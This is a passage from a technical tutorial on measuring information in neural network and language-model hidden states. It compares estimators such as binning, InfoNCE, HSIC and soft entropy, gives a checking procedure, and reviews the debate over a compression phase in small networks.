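| Usable information | Certain decoders recover less about the input | The decoders allowed | None, if they can rescale their input |
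| Geometry | States lie closer together or vary in fewer directions | The distance or dimension, and any normalisation | Raw distances shrink, ratios do not |

A fixed resolution is easiest to defend when it matches something real, such as the number format a system uses to store its hidden states. Otherwise the cell size is arbitrary, and the analyst should at least report results for several sizes.

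### Adding noise

Goldfeld and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and measurement, so the network can't store information in arbitrarily small differences. I(X;Z) becomes finite, depends on the weights, and obeys the data processing inequality. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that can still be told apart despite the noise.

Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a single tanh neuron that must separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. At first all four outputs coincide. Training spreads them out, and then the three that belong together merge near tanh's lower limit. If the outputs were always either perfectly distinguishable or fully merged, the information would rise from 0 to 2 bits and then fall to 1.5 and about 0.81. With a noise level of 0.01, they saw the two drops after roughly 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much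 more noise, the three outputs were never distinguishable, and the information only rose. Whether the same training process counts as compression can thus depend on the chosen noise level.

Moderate noise reduces performance only slightly. Goldfeld and colleagues' digit classifier made about 50 errors without noise, 51 at a noise level of 0.1 and 86 at 0.2, but 2,200 at 0.5.

When the noise is part of the network, a fall in information caused by rescaling reflects a real change in what the network can do. If the activations shrink by a factor of 10 and the next weights grow to compensate, those weights also amplify the noise. When an analyst adds noise only to measure a finished language model, the noise level is as arbitrary as a bin width, and the same rescaling changes the measured information without changing the model's outputs.

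### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the case of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it contains everything that the original does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is nearly useless to a reader without the key. They therefore define information relative to a set V of permitted decoders. Each decoder f takes a representation z and returns a probability f[z](y) for every possible target y. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best decoder in the set:

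H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[z](y).

H_V(Y) is the same minimum when the decoders do not see Z, and the usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

The set V must allow decoders to ignore Z, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it equals the variance that a linear regression explains, up to a constant factor.

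The four-input example shows how usable information differs from exact information. Two inputs have the target "low" and two have "high", and each decoder uses a single threshold, with any probabilities on either side. If the low inputs have activations 0.1 and 0.2 and the high ones 0.8 and 0.9, a threshold at 0.5 extracts the full 1 bit. If the low inputs instead have 0.1 and 0.8 and the high ones 0.2 and 0.9, the exact information is still 1 bit, but the best threshold extracts only about 0.31 bits. A later layer that moved both low inputs below both high ones would raise the usable information from about 0.31 bits to 1.

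So processing can increase usable information, and the data processing inequality does not apply to it. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because making information easier to use is much of what a neural network does. Measuring usable information also answers Amjad and Geiger's objection to the original bottleneck, that exact information cannot distinguish a simple decision rule from a complicated one.

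Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. A decoder may predict Y easily from Z but not Z from Y, as when Y is a function of Z that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds a conditional version, which measures the usable information Z provides about Y beyond what another variable already provides. An analyst could use it to measure how much usable information a layer adds to the one before.

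*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single examples. Its value can be negative. For example, if the best decoder gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 without the hidden state and 0.25 with it, the value is −1 bit.

The input is compressed when I_V(Z→X) falls, meaning that the permitted decoders recover less about X. This does not show that the information is gone, because recovery also depends on the decoder. On the same 100 prompts, Słowikowski and Majewski's method recovered 73% exactly at its standard settings and 96% at its most thorough, while SIPIT recovered all of them. A simple decoder without access to the model's weights would presumably do much worse. Analysts who report a fall in usable information therefore need to name the decoders and use the same ones at every layer.

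Restricting the decoders also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. A richer set of decoders can find more complicated relationships, but its bound is looser and it needs more data.

### Geometric measures

The remaining option is to measure the arrangement of the states without converting it to bits. Goldfeld and colleagues compare distances between representations of the same digit with distances between representations of different digits. In their classifier, the two sets of distances overlapped heavily in the early layers but separated in the later layers after a single pass through the training data.

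Whether a network appears to compress its states can depend on the geometric measure used. Nikolaou and colleagues extended each of 100 prompts with 1,000 different tokens and ran them through GPT-2 Small. From the first layer to the last, the intrinsic dimension of the resulting states, roughly the number of directions in which they vary locally, fell from 20.8 to 16.4, while the smallest distance between them rose from 1.85 to 4.64. The states became easier to tell apart even as they varied in fewer directions, which fits the view that the network reorganises information without destroying it.

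Distances between hidden states need careful interpretation because the states' norms tend to grow with depth. Von Strauss found that this growth accounts for much of the increase in distance in Llama and Qwen models. Dividing by the average norm left the separation between the closest prompts roughly stable across layers. In the most similar pairs, however, changing one token moved the last state less when the prompts were longer. By that measure, long contexts are more compressed, even though no two sampled prompts produced the same state at full precision.

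## Choosing and checking an estimator

After fixing X, Y and Z and deciding what counts as compression, an analyst needs an estimator to compute a number from a finite sample of hidden states. The common estimators measure different things, and some papers call a result "mutual information" when their procedure cannot estimate it. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman stress in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) that no estimator is accurate for every distribution, so an analyst has to know how each one fails. In the formulas that follow, n is the number of sampled states and d is the number of coordinates in each state.

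### Bins and clusters

Binning replaces each coordinate of a state with the interval it falls into, so a state with 16 coordinates becomes a string of 16 characters. The analyst counts how often each string b occurs with each input x, and puts the observed frequencies p̂ into the definition of mutual information:

Î = Σ p̂(x,b) log₂ [ p̂(x,b) / (p̂(x) p̂(b)) ].

The result depends on the sample size as well as the bin width and the scale of the activations. If every sampled state has its own string, each string occurs with only one input, so the formula returns the full entropy of X even if the states are unrelated to the inputs. If X is one of 1,000 equally common tokens, the formula would return about 10 bits for pure noise.

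No realistic sample of hidden states is large enough to prevent this. Abdelaleem and colleagues estimate that the number of samples, n, must be much larger than (A/a)^D, where A is the range of the variables, a is the width of the smallest feature in their joint distribution, and D is the total number of coordinates in the two variables. If A/a is 4, ten coordinates require well over a million samples and twenty require over a trillion. Traditional methods often fail beyond about ten coordinates.

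Binning also uses a lot of memory. OLMo2 32B, an open language model, has 64 layers and 5,120 coordinates per state, so one passage of 512 tokens produces about 168 million activations. Conklin and colleagues point out that marking each activation's place among 50 bins takes 50 times the memory, or 8.4 billion entries per passage in this case. Storing only the bin numbers would avoid this 50-fold increase, but there would still be far too few samples per cell.

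Clustering replaces the grid with k groups fitted to the data. The usual algorithm, k-means, places k centres, assigns each state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its states, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The cluster number then replaces the string b in the formula. Voita and colleagues used a version of k-means because binning was impractical even for their states of 512 numbers.

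The cluster number is a function of the state, so its exact information about X is at most I(X;Z). It is also at most log₂ k, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 clusters. Multiplying every state by the same factor doesn't change the result if the analyst refits the centres. But the method ignores all differences within a cluster, and the result depends on k and the initial centres. Small samples still push the estimate up, because a cluster with few members will look purer than it is.

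The main drawback is the computation needed to fit the clusters. Conklin and colleagues studied 150 training checkpoints of OLMo2 32B, so clustering each layer separately would have required 9,600 runs in 5,120 dimensions, plus a second pass through the model to assign the states.

### Nearest neighbours

If a state's nearest neighbour is close, the states are probably dense there, and a distribution concentrated in dense regions has low entropy. Kozachenko and Leonenko turned this idea into an estimator in 1987. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) gives the formula as

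ĥ(Z) = (d/n) Σᵢ ln ζᵢ + C(n,d),

where ζᵢ is the distance from state i to its nearest neighbour and C is a constant that depends only on the sample size and the number of coordinates. The result is a differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables, which can be negative and changes with the units of measurement. To get mutual information with a label X, the analyst computes ĥ for all states and subtracts the weighted average of ĥ within each label.

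Doubling every state adds d bits to both terms, where d is the number of coordinates, so the difference stays the same. The entropy alone therefore does not measure compression. The entropy of a layer with 4,096 coordinates would rise by 4,096 bits if its states were doubled, even though the next layer could undo the doubling.

The factor d also magnifies errors in the distances. If they are 1% too large on average, an entropy in 4,096 dimensions comes out about 59 bits too high. Errors of this size are hard to avoid, because the method assumes that the density is roughly constant out to the nearest neighbour, and in high dimensions the nearest neighbour is often almost as far away as the other points. The method also fails on duplicates. In a left-to-right model, all texts that begin with the same token have the same state at the first position, so ζ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

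Calculating the distances between the roughly 50 million pairs in a sample of 10,000 states takes comparatively little compute. For data with around ten dimensions, Abdelaleem and colleagues see little reason to prefer a neural estimator to this distance-based one.

### Kernel density with added noise

This method turns each state into the centre of a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ. It then estimates how well someone could identify the input from a random point in its cloud. If the n sampled inputs are equally likely, the estimate is

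Î = −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp( −‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ² ) ].

The estimator with 2σ² gives an upper bound on the information in the noisy states, and replacing 2σ² with 8σ² gives a lower bound. For two inputs whose states lie 3σ apart, the lower bound is 0.59 bits and the upper bound is 0.98. Halving the distance reduces them to 0.19 and 0.59 bits, although the exact information in the noiseless states is 1 bit in both cases.

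If all the states lie many σ apart, both bounds reach log₂ n, which depends only on the sample size. The choice of σ matters a great deal in high dimensions because the distances between pairs of states tend to be similar. If 10,000 states are all the same distance r apart, the upper bound is 1.4 bits when σ is about 0.7r and 12.1 bits when σ is a third of that.

For ordinary noisy data, a principled way to choose a kernel's width is to maximise the likelihood of held-out data. This does not settle the choice of width for a language model, because the model's states contain no noise for the width to match.

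### Trained neural bounds

A neural estimator trains a second network, called a critic, to give a high score T(x,z) to inputs and states that belong together and a low score to pairs matched at random. MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, maximises

I(X;Z) ≥ E_true[ T ] − ln E_random[ e^T ],

where the first average runs over true pairs and the second over random ones. The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of how much more often a pair occurs together than it would by chance. If Z copies a fair coin X, for example, the best critic gives ln 2 to matching pairs and a hugely negative score to the others. The second average is then ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, its logarithm is zero, and the bound is ln 2 nats, or 1 bit.

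The second term makes MINE unstable because a few random pairs with high scores can dominate an average of exponentials. A variant called SMILE limits the scores in that term to a fixed range, which reduces the variance, but the result may no longer be a lower bound.

InfoNCE takes a batch of K true pairs and has the critic pick out each input's own state from the K states in the batch:

Î = (1/K) Σᵢ log₂ [ e^T(xᵢ,zᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,zⱼ) ) ].

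The numerator is also one of the terms in the sum in the denominator, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K. A batch of 128 pairs therefore limits the estimate to 7 bits, and reaching 100 bits would require a batch of 2¹⁰⁰ pairs.

Staying under the ceiling is not enough. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that even a perfect critic gives at most

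I − log₂ [ (2^I − 1)/K + 1 ]

when the true value is I bits. If the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE cannot report more than 1.19 with a batch of 4 or 1.93 with a batch of 64. By the same formula, a true 7 bits gives at most about 6 with a batch of 128.

InfoNCE has this bias because multiplying all of one input's exponentiated scores by the same factor leaves the fraction unchanged. So the critic learns the ratio between true and random pairs only up to an unknown factor. Ryu and colleagues fix this by adding the option that none of the K candidates is the true partner, which determines the factor. Their corrected version was the most accurate of the estimators they compared.

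*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) compares InfoNCE with a bound called NWJ, which has no bias when the critic is perfect. When the true mutual information was large and the batch small, NWJ's estimates varied widely from batch to batch, while InfoNCE's were stable but too low.

All these methods require training a critic for every layer and checkpoint, ideally several times. With finite data the critic also overfits, and the estimate on its training pairs can exceed the true value without any visible sign in the training curve.

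### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

HSIC tests whether examples that are similar in one variable are also similar in another. The analyst first computes a kernel, a similarity score, for every pair of examples. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x,x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2σ² ),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The scores for the two variables fill two n × n matrices, K_X and K_Y. Multiplying by a centring matrix H on both sides removes the average of every row and column, and the estimate is

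HSIC = tr( K_X H K_Y H ) / (n − 1)².

The trace in the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies matching entries of the two centred kernel matrices and adds up the products. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent, so it is a valid measure of dependence. But its formula has no log probabilities, and its values are not in bits.

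A change of scale makes the difference plain. When σ is large compared with the distances, exp(−s) is close to 1 − s, and the kernel becomes

k(x,x′) ≈ 1 − ( ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2 x·x′ ) / 2σ².

Centring removes the constant and every term that involves only one of the two vectors, which leaves x·x′/σ². Doubling all the vectors of one variable therefore multiplies HSIC by about four, but it does not change mutual information.

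Rescaling a variable can change its HSIC with another variable without changing their mutual information. For example, a variable with two equally likely values that copies a fair coin shares 1 bit of information with the coin, however far apart the values are. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, doubling the distance between the values multiplies HSIC by 3.9 if they start 0.2σ apart and by 2.2 if they start σ apart. When a variable has many distinct values and the kernel is narrow, doubling the distances can lower HSIC, because each example ends up similar only to itself.

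Qian and colleagues use HSIC to estimate what they call mutual information between a reasoning model's states and the correct answer. They searched for a kernel width σ between 50 and 400, in the same units as the states, so a model could get a higher score just because its state vectors are longer. This problem especially affects comparisons between models.

The HSIC values that Qian and colleagues report also do not fit their formula. With a Gaussian kernel, each centred kernel matrix has non-negative eigenvalues that add up to at most n − 1. The trace of the two matrices' product therefore cannot exceed (n − 1)², and HSIC cannot exceed 1, yet they report averages as high as 4.04. They also plot curves for individual problems without defining n, although the formula needs several examples at each point.

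Normalisation differs between papers too. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) defines HSIC without dividing by (n − 1)², which for 100 examples makes the value 9,801 times larger. The same paper describes the standard remedy, centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = HSIC(X,Y) / √( HSIC(X,X) HSIC(Y,Y) ).

CKA lies between 0 and 1, and any common factor cancels. With a Gaussian kernel, σ must also scale with the data. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) sets σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) shows that as σ grows, CKA with a Gaussian kernel approaches CKA with a linear kernel and the gap shrinks as 1/σ², so the Gaussian kernel adds little if the fraction is large.

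### Matrix-based entropy

Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly a set of states spreads over different directions, without any X or Y. It starts from a matrix Z of n states and computes the eigenvalues λᵢ of ZZᵀ, the table of dot products between states. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and the most common version is

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

*Layer by Layer* defines a family of measures that includes this one. Four states of equal length at right angles to each other have an entropy of 2 bits, and four copies of one state have an entropy of 0. The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the smaller of n and d, so prompts of different lengths have different maximums unless the analyst corrects for length.

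Multiplying all the states by 2 doesn't change the entropy, because the shares stay the same. But if only the first of the four perpendicular states is lengthened, to 100 times the length of the others, its share rises to 99.97% and the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.004, even though the four states are as easy to tell apart as before.

This happens in real models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that if the first token's squared length is c times the total for all the other tokens, the largest share is at least c/(c + 1). When they removed the feed-forward network's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, at the layer where that token's length jumps, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

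*Layer by Layer* also states a theorem in which the entropy H(Z) is an upper bound on I(X;Z), and interprets H(Z) as matrix-based entropy. Under that interpretation, the bound fails in simple cases. Suppose 1,000 equally likely inputs produce 1,000 different states that all lie in one plane. I(X;Z) is then about 10 bits, but the states span only two directions, so their matrix-based entropy is at most 1 bit. Matrix-based entropy is useful for describing geometry and takes little compute, because it needs only one matrix decomposition per prompt, but it is not a substitute for mutual information.

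### Soft entropy

*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) introduced soft entropy, and Conklin and colleagues adapted it to large language models. It resembles binning, except that each state belongs partly to every bin. The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide each state by its length, so that it lies on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Draw m reference points at random on the same sphere. Conklin and colleagues use 100 per layer.
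3. Compute the cosine between the state and each reference point, and divide it by a temperature ε.
4. Apply softmax, which turns the m results into weights that add up to 1. Nearby reference points get most of the weight.
5. Average the weights over all states, compute the Shannon entropy of the average, and divide by log m so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

To estimate input information, the analyst groups the states by their value of X, computes the entropy within each group, and subtracts the weighted average of these entropies from the overall entropy.

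Suppose there are two reference points and two equally common tokens. States of one token have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and states of the other have 0.1 and 0.9. The overall average is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Within each token the entropy is 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 0.53 bits. The exact value is 1 bit, because the state identifies the token perfectly. In general, soft entropy gives the information that X carries about a reference point drawn at random according to the weights. With enough data, and before the division by log m, this value cannot exceed the exact one.

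The temperature decides how sharp the assignment is. Conklin and colleagues derive the approximation

ε ≈ 1 / √( 2 d ln m ).

For d = 4,096 and m = 100, ln m is 4.605, the square root is about 194, and ε is about 0.005. For d = 512, ε is about 0.015. The temperature has to be this low because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 coordinates, their cosines are typically only 1/64, or about 0.016, away from zero. At a temperature of 1, all 100 weights would be almost equal for every state, and the estimated information would be close to zero. At a temperature of 0.005, a reference point whose cosine is 0.016 higher than another's gets about 20 times the other's weight.

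The formula uses the fact that, with m reference points, the measured departure from uniformity can be at most log m. Conklin and colleagues choose ε so that a single smoothed state departs from uniformity by that amount, which makes models with different numbers of coordinates comparable. In practice they use tighter bounds than the approximation.

Because the first step discards vector length, rescaling the states doesn't affect soft entropy, but the estimate misses anything the model stores in the length. Conklin and colleagues cite work suggesting that length mostly reflects token frequency. Unlike rescaling, adding the same large vector to every state lowers the estimate, because it pushes all the states towards one point on the sphere, even though the exact information is unchanged.

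Conklin and colleagues repeated one analysis with 50 reference points instead of 100 and found the same overall pattern, with slightly higher values. They compare this to ordinary binning, where they say more bins reduce mutual information, although splitting existing bins can never reduce it. Dividing by log m may explain part of the difference, since that alone would make an unchanged value 15% smaller with 100 points than with 50.

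The method is fast for its purpose because it needs only one pass through the model and can use the same reference points throughout. Processing 10,000 passages took between 10 minutes on two H100 graphics processors and 70 minutes on eight, depending on the model.

### Ceilings and changes of scale

Knowing the highest value the estimator could have returned, and how its estimate changes when every state vector is multiplied by two, helps to interpret a published value. This scaling leaves exact mutual information unchanged.

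| Estimator | Unit | Highest possible value | Effect of doubling every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins of fixed width | Bits | log₂ n | Usually rises |
| k clusters | Bits | log₂ k | None, if refitted |
| Nearest neighbours | Bits or nats | No fixed ceiling | None on the difference, but each entropy rises by d bits |
| Kernel density with fixed noise | Bits | log₂ n | Rises |
| MINE | Bits or nats | No fixed ceiling | None, if the retrained critic adapts |
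| InfoNCE | Bits or nats | log₂ K | None, if the retrained critic adapts |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel of fixed width | None | 1 | Up to four times higher, or lower if the kernel is narrow |
| Matrix-based entropy | Bits or nats | Logarithm of n or d, whichever is smaller | None |
| Soft entropy | Share of the maximum | 1 | None |

### How much information a sample can establish

Part of the problem behind the ceiling on InfoNCE is unavoidable, whichever formula is used. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee from a small sample that mutual information is large.

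The argument starts with the bound behind MINE, which is the average of the critic's score T over true pairs minus the natural log of the average of e^T over random pairs. Suppose the critic gives its highest possible score, F, to all N true pairs in a sample and 0 to all N random pairs. The estimate is then F. But a kind of random pair that has probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from the sample. If such pairs also scored F, the true average of e^T would be at least e^F/N. An estimate that allows for this possibility cannot exceed F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N.

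Their first general result extends this limit to every method that uses the full distribution of true pairs but only N samples of random pairs. For a million samples, ln N is 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits.

In the more realistic case, the method has only N true pairs. McAllester and Stratos prove that a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence for every distribution will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 47 bits for a million samples. The proof resembles the birthday problem. If a million sampled passages are all different, the source might contain 10¹⁴ equally likely passages or infinitely many. Repeats would be improbable in either case, so we can't tell from the sample which is true. A source with 10¹⁴ such passages has an entropy of about 47 bits, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy.

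If each token adds 3 bits of uncertainty given the text before it, a 100-token prompt contains 300 bits. Under the looser limit, an estimator would need about 10⁴⁴ samples to guarantee that much. So when a study reports 15 bits of input information with whole prompts as X, the value may depend more on the sample than on the model.

The limit matters much less when X or Y is small, such as a single token or a two-way label. It also applies only to guaranteed lower bounds that make no assumptions. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating H(X) and H(X|Z) separately, each from the loss of a trained predictor, and subtracting the second from the first. Each loss is an upper bound on its entropy, and the limit does not apply to upper bounds. But their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information. Usable information is calculated by the same subtraction, but there the difference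 is itself the quantity of interest.

### When neural estimates can be trusted

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested neural estimators on data with known mutual information. They generated pairs of variables from ten hidden dimensions that shared 4 bits, then passed each variable through a fixed random network with 500 outputs. InfoNCE and SMILE gave estimates close to 4 bits from a few hundred samples, fewer than the 500 coordinates of each variable.

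That success depended on the small number of hidden dimensions. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 dimensions, the critics recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 dimensions, each carried only 0.008 bits, which was too little to detect, and the estimates stayed far below the true value.

Accuracy also depended on the amount of information. When the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7, its maximum for batches of 128, while SMILE greatly overestimated the value as the sample grew. Abdelaleem and colleagues got accurate results at 8 bits by adding an information bottleneck to the estimator, which made the critic's internal representations random and penalised them for carrying too much information.

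They also propose a rule for when to stop training. The analyst tracks the estimate on held-out pairs, finds the point where it peaks, and reports the estimate on the training pairs at that point. Pairs of noisy images that shared only the identity of a handwritten digit had about 3.3 bits of mutual information. The full procedure estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 examples.

These results favour asking narrow questions of a language model, such as how much information a state shares with a sentiment label, because that information plausibly lies in a few dimensions. The information a state shares with a long prompt is probably spread over more dimensions and may well exceed the 10 bits or so that the tests covered.

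A newer study suggests that estimates can be unreliable even for small amounts of information. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) examined estimates for protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. They had previously measured whether the later layers of one such model lose information about interactions between several mutations. The first run gave a difference of −0.107, but a second run with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017.

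Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then built synthetic data with 4,096 and 5,120 coordinates, which are also common widths for language models. All three types of estimator they tried gave stable results across random seeds and ranked stronger signals above weaker ones, but all of them missed much of the known information. Agreement across seeds therefore does not show that an estimate is accurate. When the researchers supplied the direction that contained the signal, the critic recovered 98.7% of the information at the smaller width and 93.3% at the larger. This control also reduced the critic's input to one dimension, so it does not show whether the failure came from having to find the direction or from the number of dimensions.

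Details that papers rarely report also changed the results. Pairing the examples differently when evaluating the same trained critic raised the average estimate by 0.30 to 0.35. In one case, the same code and seed gave −0.064 on one machine and +0.623 on another with a different graphics processor. The original statistic divided the final layer's value by the highest value across layers. The highest of 31 noisy estimates is usually too high, so claiming a peak in the middle layers requires stronger evidence than claiming a difference between two layers chosen in advance.

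### A checking procedure

An analyst can run the following checks on any estimator, using the same number of states, coordinates and labels as the real study. The checks that alter labels do not apply to matrix-based entropy, which does not use them.

1. **Use data with a known answer.** A simple version keeps the model's real states and invents the label. Pick a random direction, label each state by whether its projection is above or below the median, and the states contain exactly 1 bit about the label. Flipping 11% of the labels at random reduces this to 0.5 bits. To test larger values, use pairs of Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, which share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits per independent pair. HSIC cannot return these values, but it should at least rank them correctly.

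2. **Shuffle the labels.** Reassigning the values of X or Y to states at random destroys any real relationship while keeping the frequency of each label. Whatever the estimator still reports is bias. Repeat the shuffle many times to see how much the result varies, and retrain the critic each time if there is one. In a study of reasoning, pairing each trace with the answer to a different problem does the same job.

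3. **Measure an untrained model.** Run the same texts through the same architecture with random weights. Such a model also keeps the whole prompt almost surely, so a fall in estimated information there cannot come from learning. If the trained model shows the same curve across layers, the architecture, the tokens or the estimator is probably responsible.

4. **Vary the sample size.** Abdelaleem and colleagues split the data into γ equal parts, average the estimates from the parts, and repeat this for γ from 1 to 10. If the averages are 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2 bits for one, two and three parts, a straight line through them reaches 2.0 bits at γ = 0, which stands for unlimited data. If the points curve strongly, they advise reporting that the estimate failed. A straight line is not proof of success, since a critic that is too simple can be wrong by the same amount at every sample size.

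5. **Vary the resolution.** Change the bin width, number of clusters, noise level, kernel bandwidth, or number of reference points and temperature, over a range chosen before looking at the results. A neural critic also needs enough internal dimensions, so increase them until the estimate stops rising. A conclusion that holds only at one setting describes that setting.

6. **Rescale the activations.** Multiply all the states at one layer by 2 and then by 10, and compare the changes with those in the table. Then lengthen only the first token's state, and separately add one constant vector to every state. Each of these changes is reversible, so the exact information stays the same, and any movement in the estimate shows how much of a difference between layers could come from geometry alone.

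7. **Try a second estimator that fails differently.** Soft entropy ignores length and clustering does not, so agreement between them is worth something. HSIC and CKA share their kernels and are a poor pair. Even three estimators can agree and be wrong, as in the protein study, so agreement counts only for methods that have already passed the test with a known answer.

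## The dispute over a compression phase in small networks

In the most famous information-plane study, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. Other researchers repeated the experiment with a different activation function or different bins and got different curves, which illustrates how this kind of analysis goes wrong. The dispute is now mostly of historical interest, and it cannot settle anything about language models because its main test case had a few dozen neurons. But researchers have since looked for the same two phases in language-model pretraining.

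### The 2017 experiment

The network had 12 binary inputs, hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, and two output neurons. The hidden neurons used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The inputs represented 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, giving 4,096 possible patterns. The label, 0 or 1, depended on a score that does not change when the sphere is rotated. The patterns fall into 64 groups whose members are rotations of one another, so a summary that keeps all the information about the label needs at most log₂ 64 = 6 of the input's 12 bits.

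Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network on 85% of the patterns with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. They divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins, computed both information values for every layer over all 4,096 patterns, and averaged the results over 50 networks with different random starting weights. Target information rose during the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data. Over thousands more epochs, input information fell, and the layers' binned values ended close to the optimal curve.

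They attributed the second phase to noise in training. Early on, different batches pushed the weights in roughly the same direction, which they called drift. After about 350 epochs, the average push was tiny compared with the differences between batches, so the weights wandered almost at random among settings with low error. They called this diffusion and argued that it makes the weights as random as the training error allows. In their view, this maximises H(X|Z), the uncertainty about the input given the layer, and so minimises I(X;Z).

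The theory also provided a reason for having many layers. If the number of training steps grows exponentially with the amount of compression, splitting the compression across layers takes fewer steps. Removing 6 nats in one layer would take about e⁶ ≈ 403 steps in suitable units, while three layers that each remove 2 nats would need 3e² ≈ 22. In the experiment, a network with one hidden layer still had low information about the target after 10,000 epochs, while a network with six had all the target information at its output within 400.

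Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that compression could explain the success of deep learning if their findings held for other networks and tasks. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the labels, and they attributed most of the overfitting to compression. On a larger task, recognising handwritten digits, they examined only the gradients and did not estimate the information.

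### Saturation and the choice of bins

In their challenge, presented at a conference in 2018, Saxe et al. reproduced both phases with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs but has no upper limit. They used 100 equal bins covering every activation seen during training. Input information rose in all the ReLU layers and never fell. The same contrast between tanh and ReLU appeared in a larger network trained on handwritten digits, using a kernel density estimator, and on the original task, using a nearest-neighbour estimator.

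To explain the difference, Saxe et al. analysed a single hidden neuron that computes tanh(wX), where X has a standard normal distribution and w is the weight. As w grows, the neuron saturates, meaning that its outputs crowd towards −1 and 1. With 30 bins, the two outermost bins together hold about 9% of the outputs at w = 1, 87% at w = 10 and 99% at w = 100, so the binned information falls towards 1 bit. With ReLU, half the outputs land in the zero bin whatever the weight, but the other half spread over more bins as w grows, so the information keeps rising.

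Tanh networks usually start with small weights. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function. Learning a harder task requires larger weights, which push some neurons into saturation, and binned information then falls.

Saxe et al. also made the compression disappear by changing only the bins. They spaced the bin edges evenly along each neuron's total input, before tanh is applied, which makes the bins narrow where tanh saturates. Most layers of the same network then showed no compression. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest layers lost information, near the end of training, when some tanh outputs became too similar for the computer to distinguish.

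### Tests of generalisation and gradient noise

To measure mutual information without binning, Saxe et al. used linear networks, which have no activation function. If the inputs are Gaussian and the analyst adds Gaussian noise of a chosen size to the hidden layer, the mutual information can be calculated exactly. One linear network generalised well without compressing. Another, trained on as many examples as it had input units, overfitted badly and did not compress either. When Saxe et al. trained the tanh network on only 30% of the patterns, it compressed strongly while overfitting modestly.

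Saxe et al. tested the role of noise by training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every update from the whole training set and so removes the noise from sampling batches. Tanh networks still compressed, much as they did when each update came from a single random example, and ReLU networks did not compress with either method. The gradients also shifted from drift to diffusion in networks that never compressed.

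Saxe et al. also found a gap in the theory. Diffusion may randomise which weights a training run ends with, but there is no general reason why random weights should maximise H(X|Z), the uncertainty about which input produced a given state in one finished network.

In a further experiment, Saxe et al. showed how a network can discard irrelevant input without any visible compression. They trained a linear network with 30 useful inputs and 70 that carried only noise. Information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate later phase. Information about the whole input, I(X;Z), showed no compression phase, so measuring it alone would not have revealed this fall.

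### The reply about estimation

The original authors had already replied in 2017, in the public review of the conference paper. They wrote, "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen recount in *Information Bottleneck* (2021). Saxe et al. responded by adding kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimates, which again showed no compression in ReLU layers. Noshad and colleagues later tried a new estimator on the ReLU counterexample and did observe both phases.

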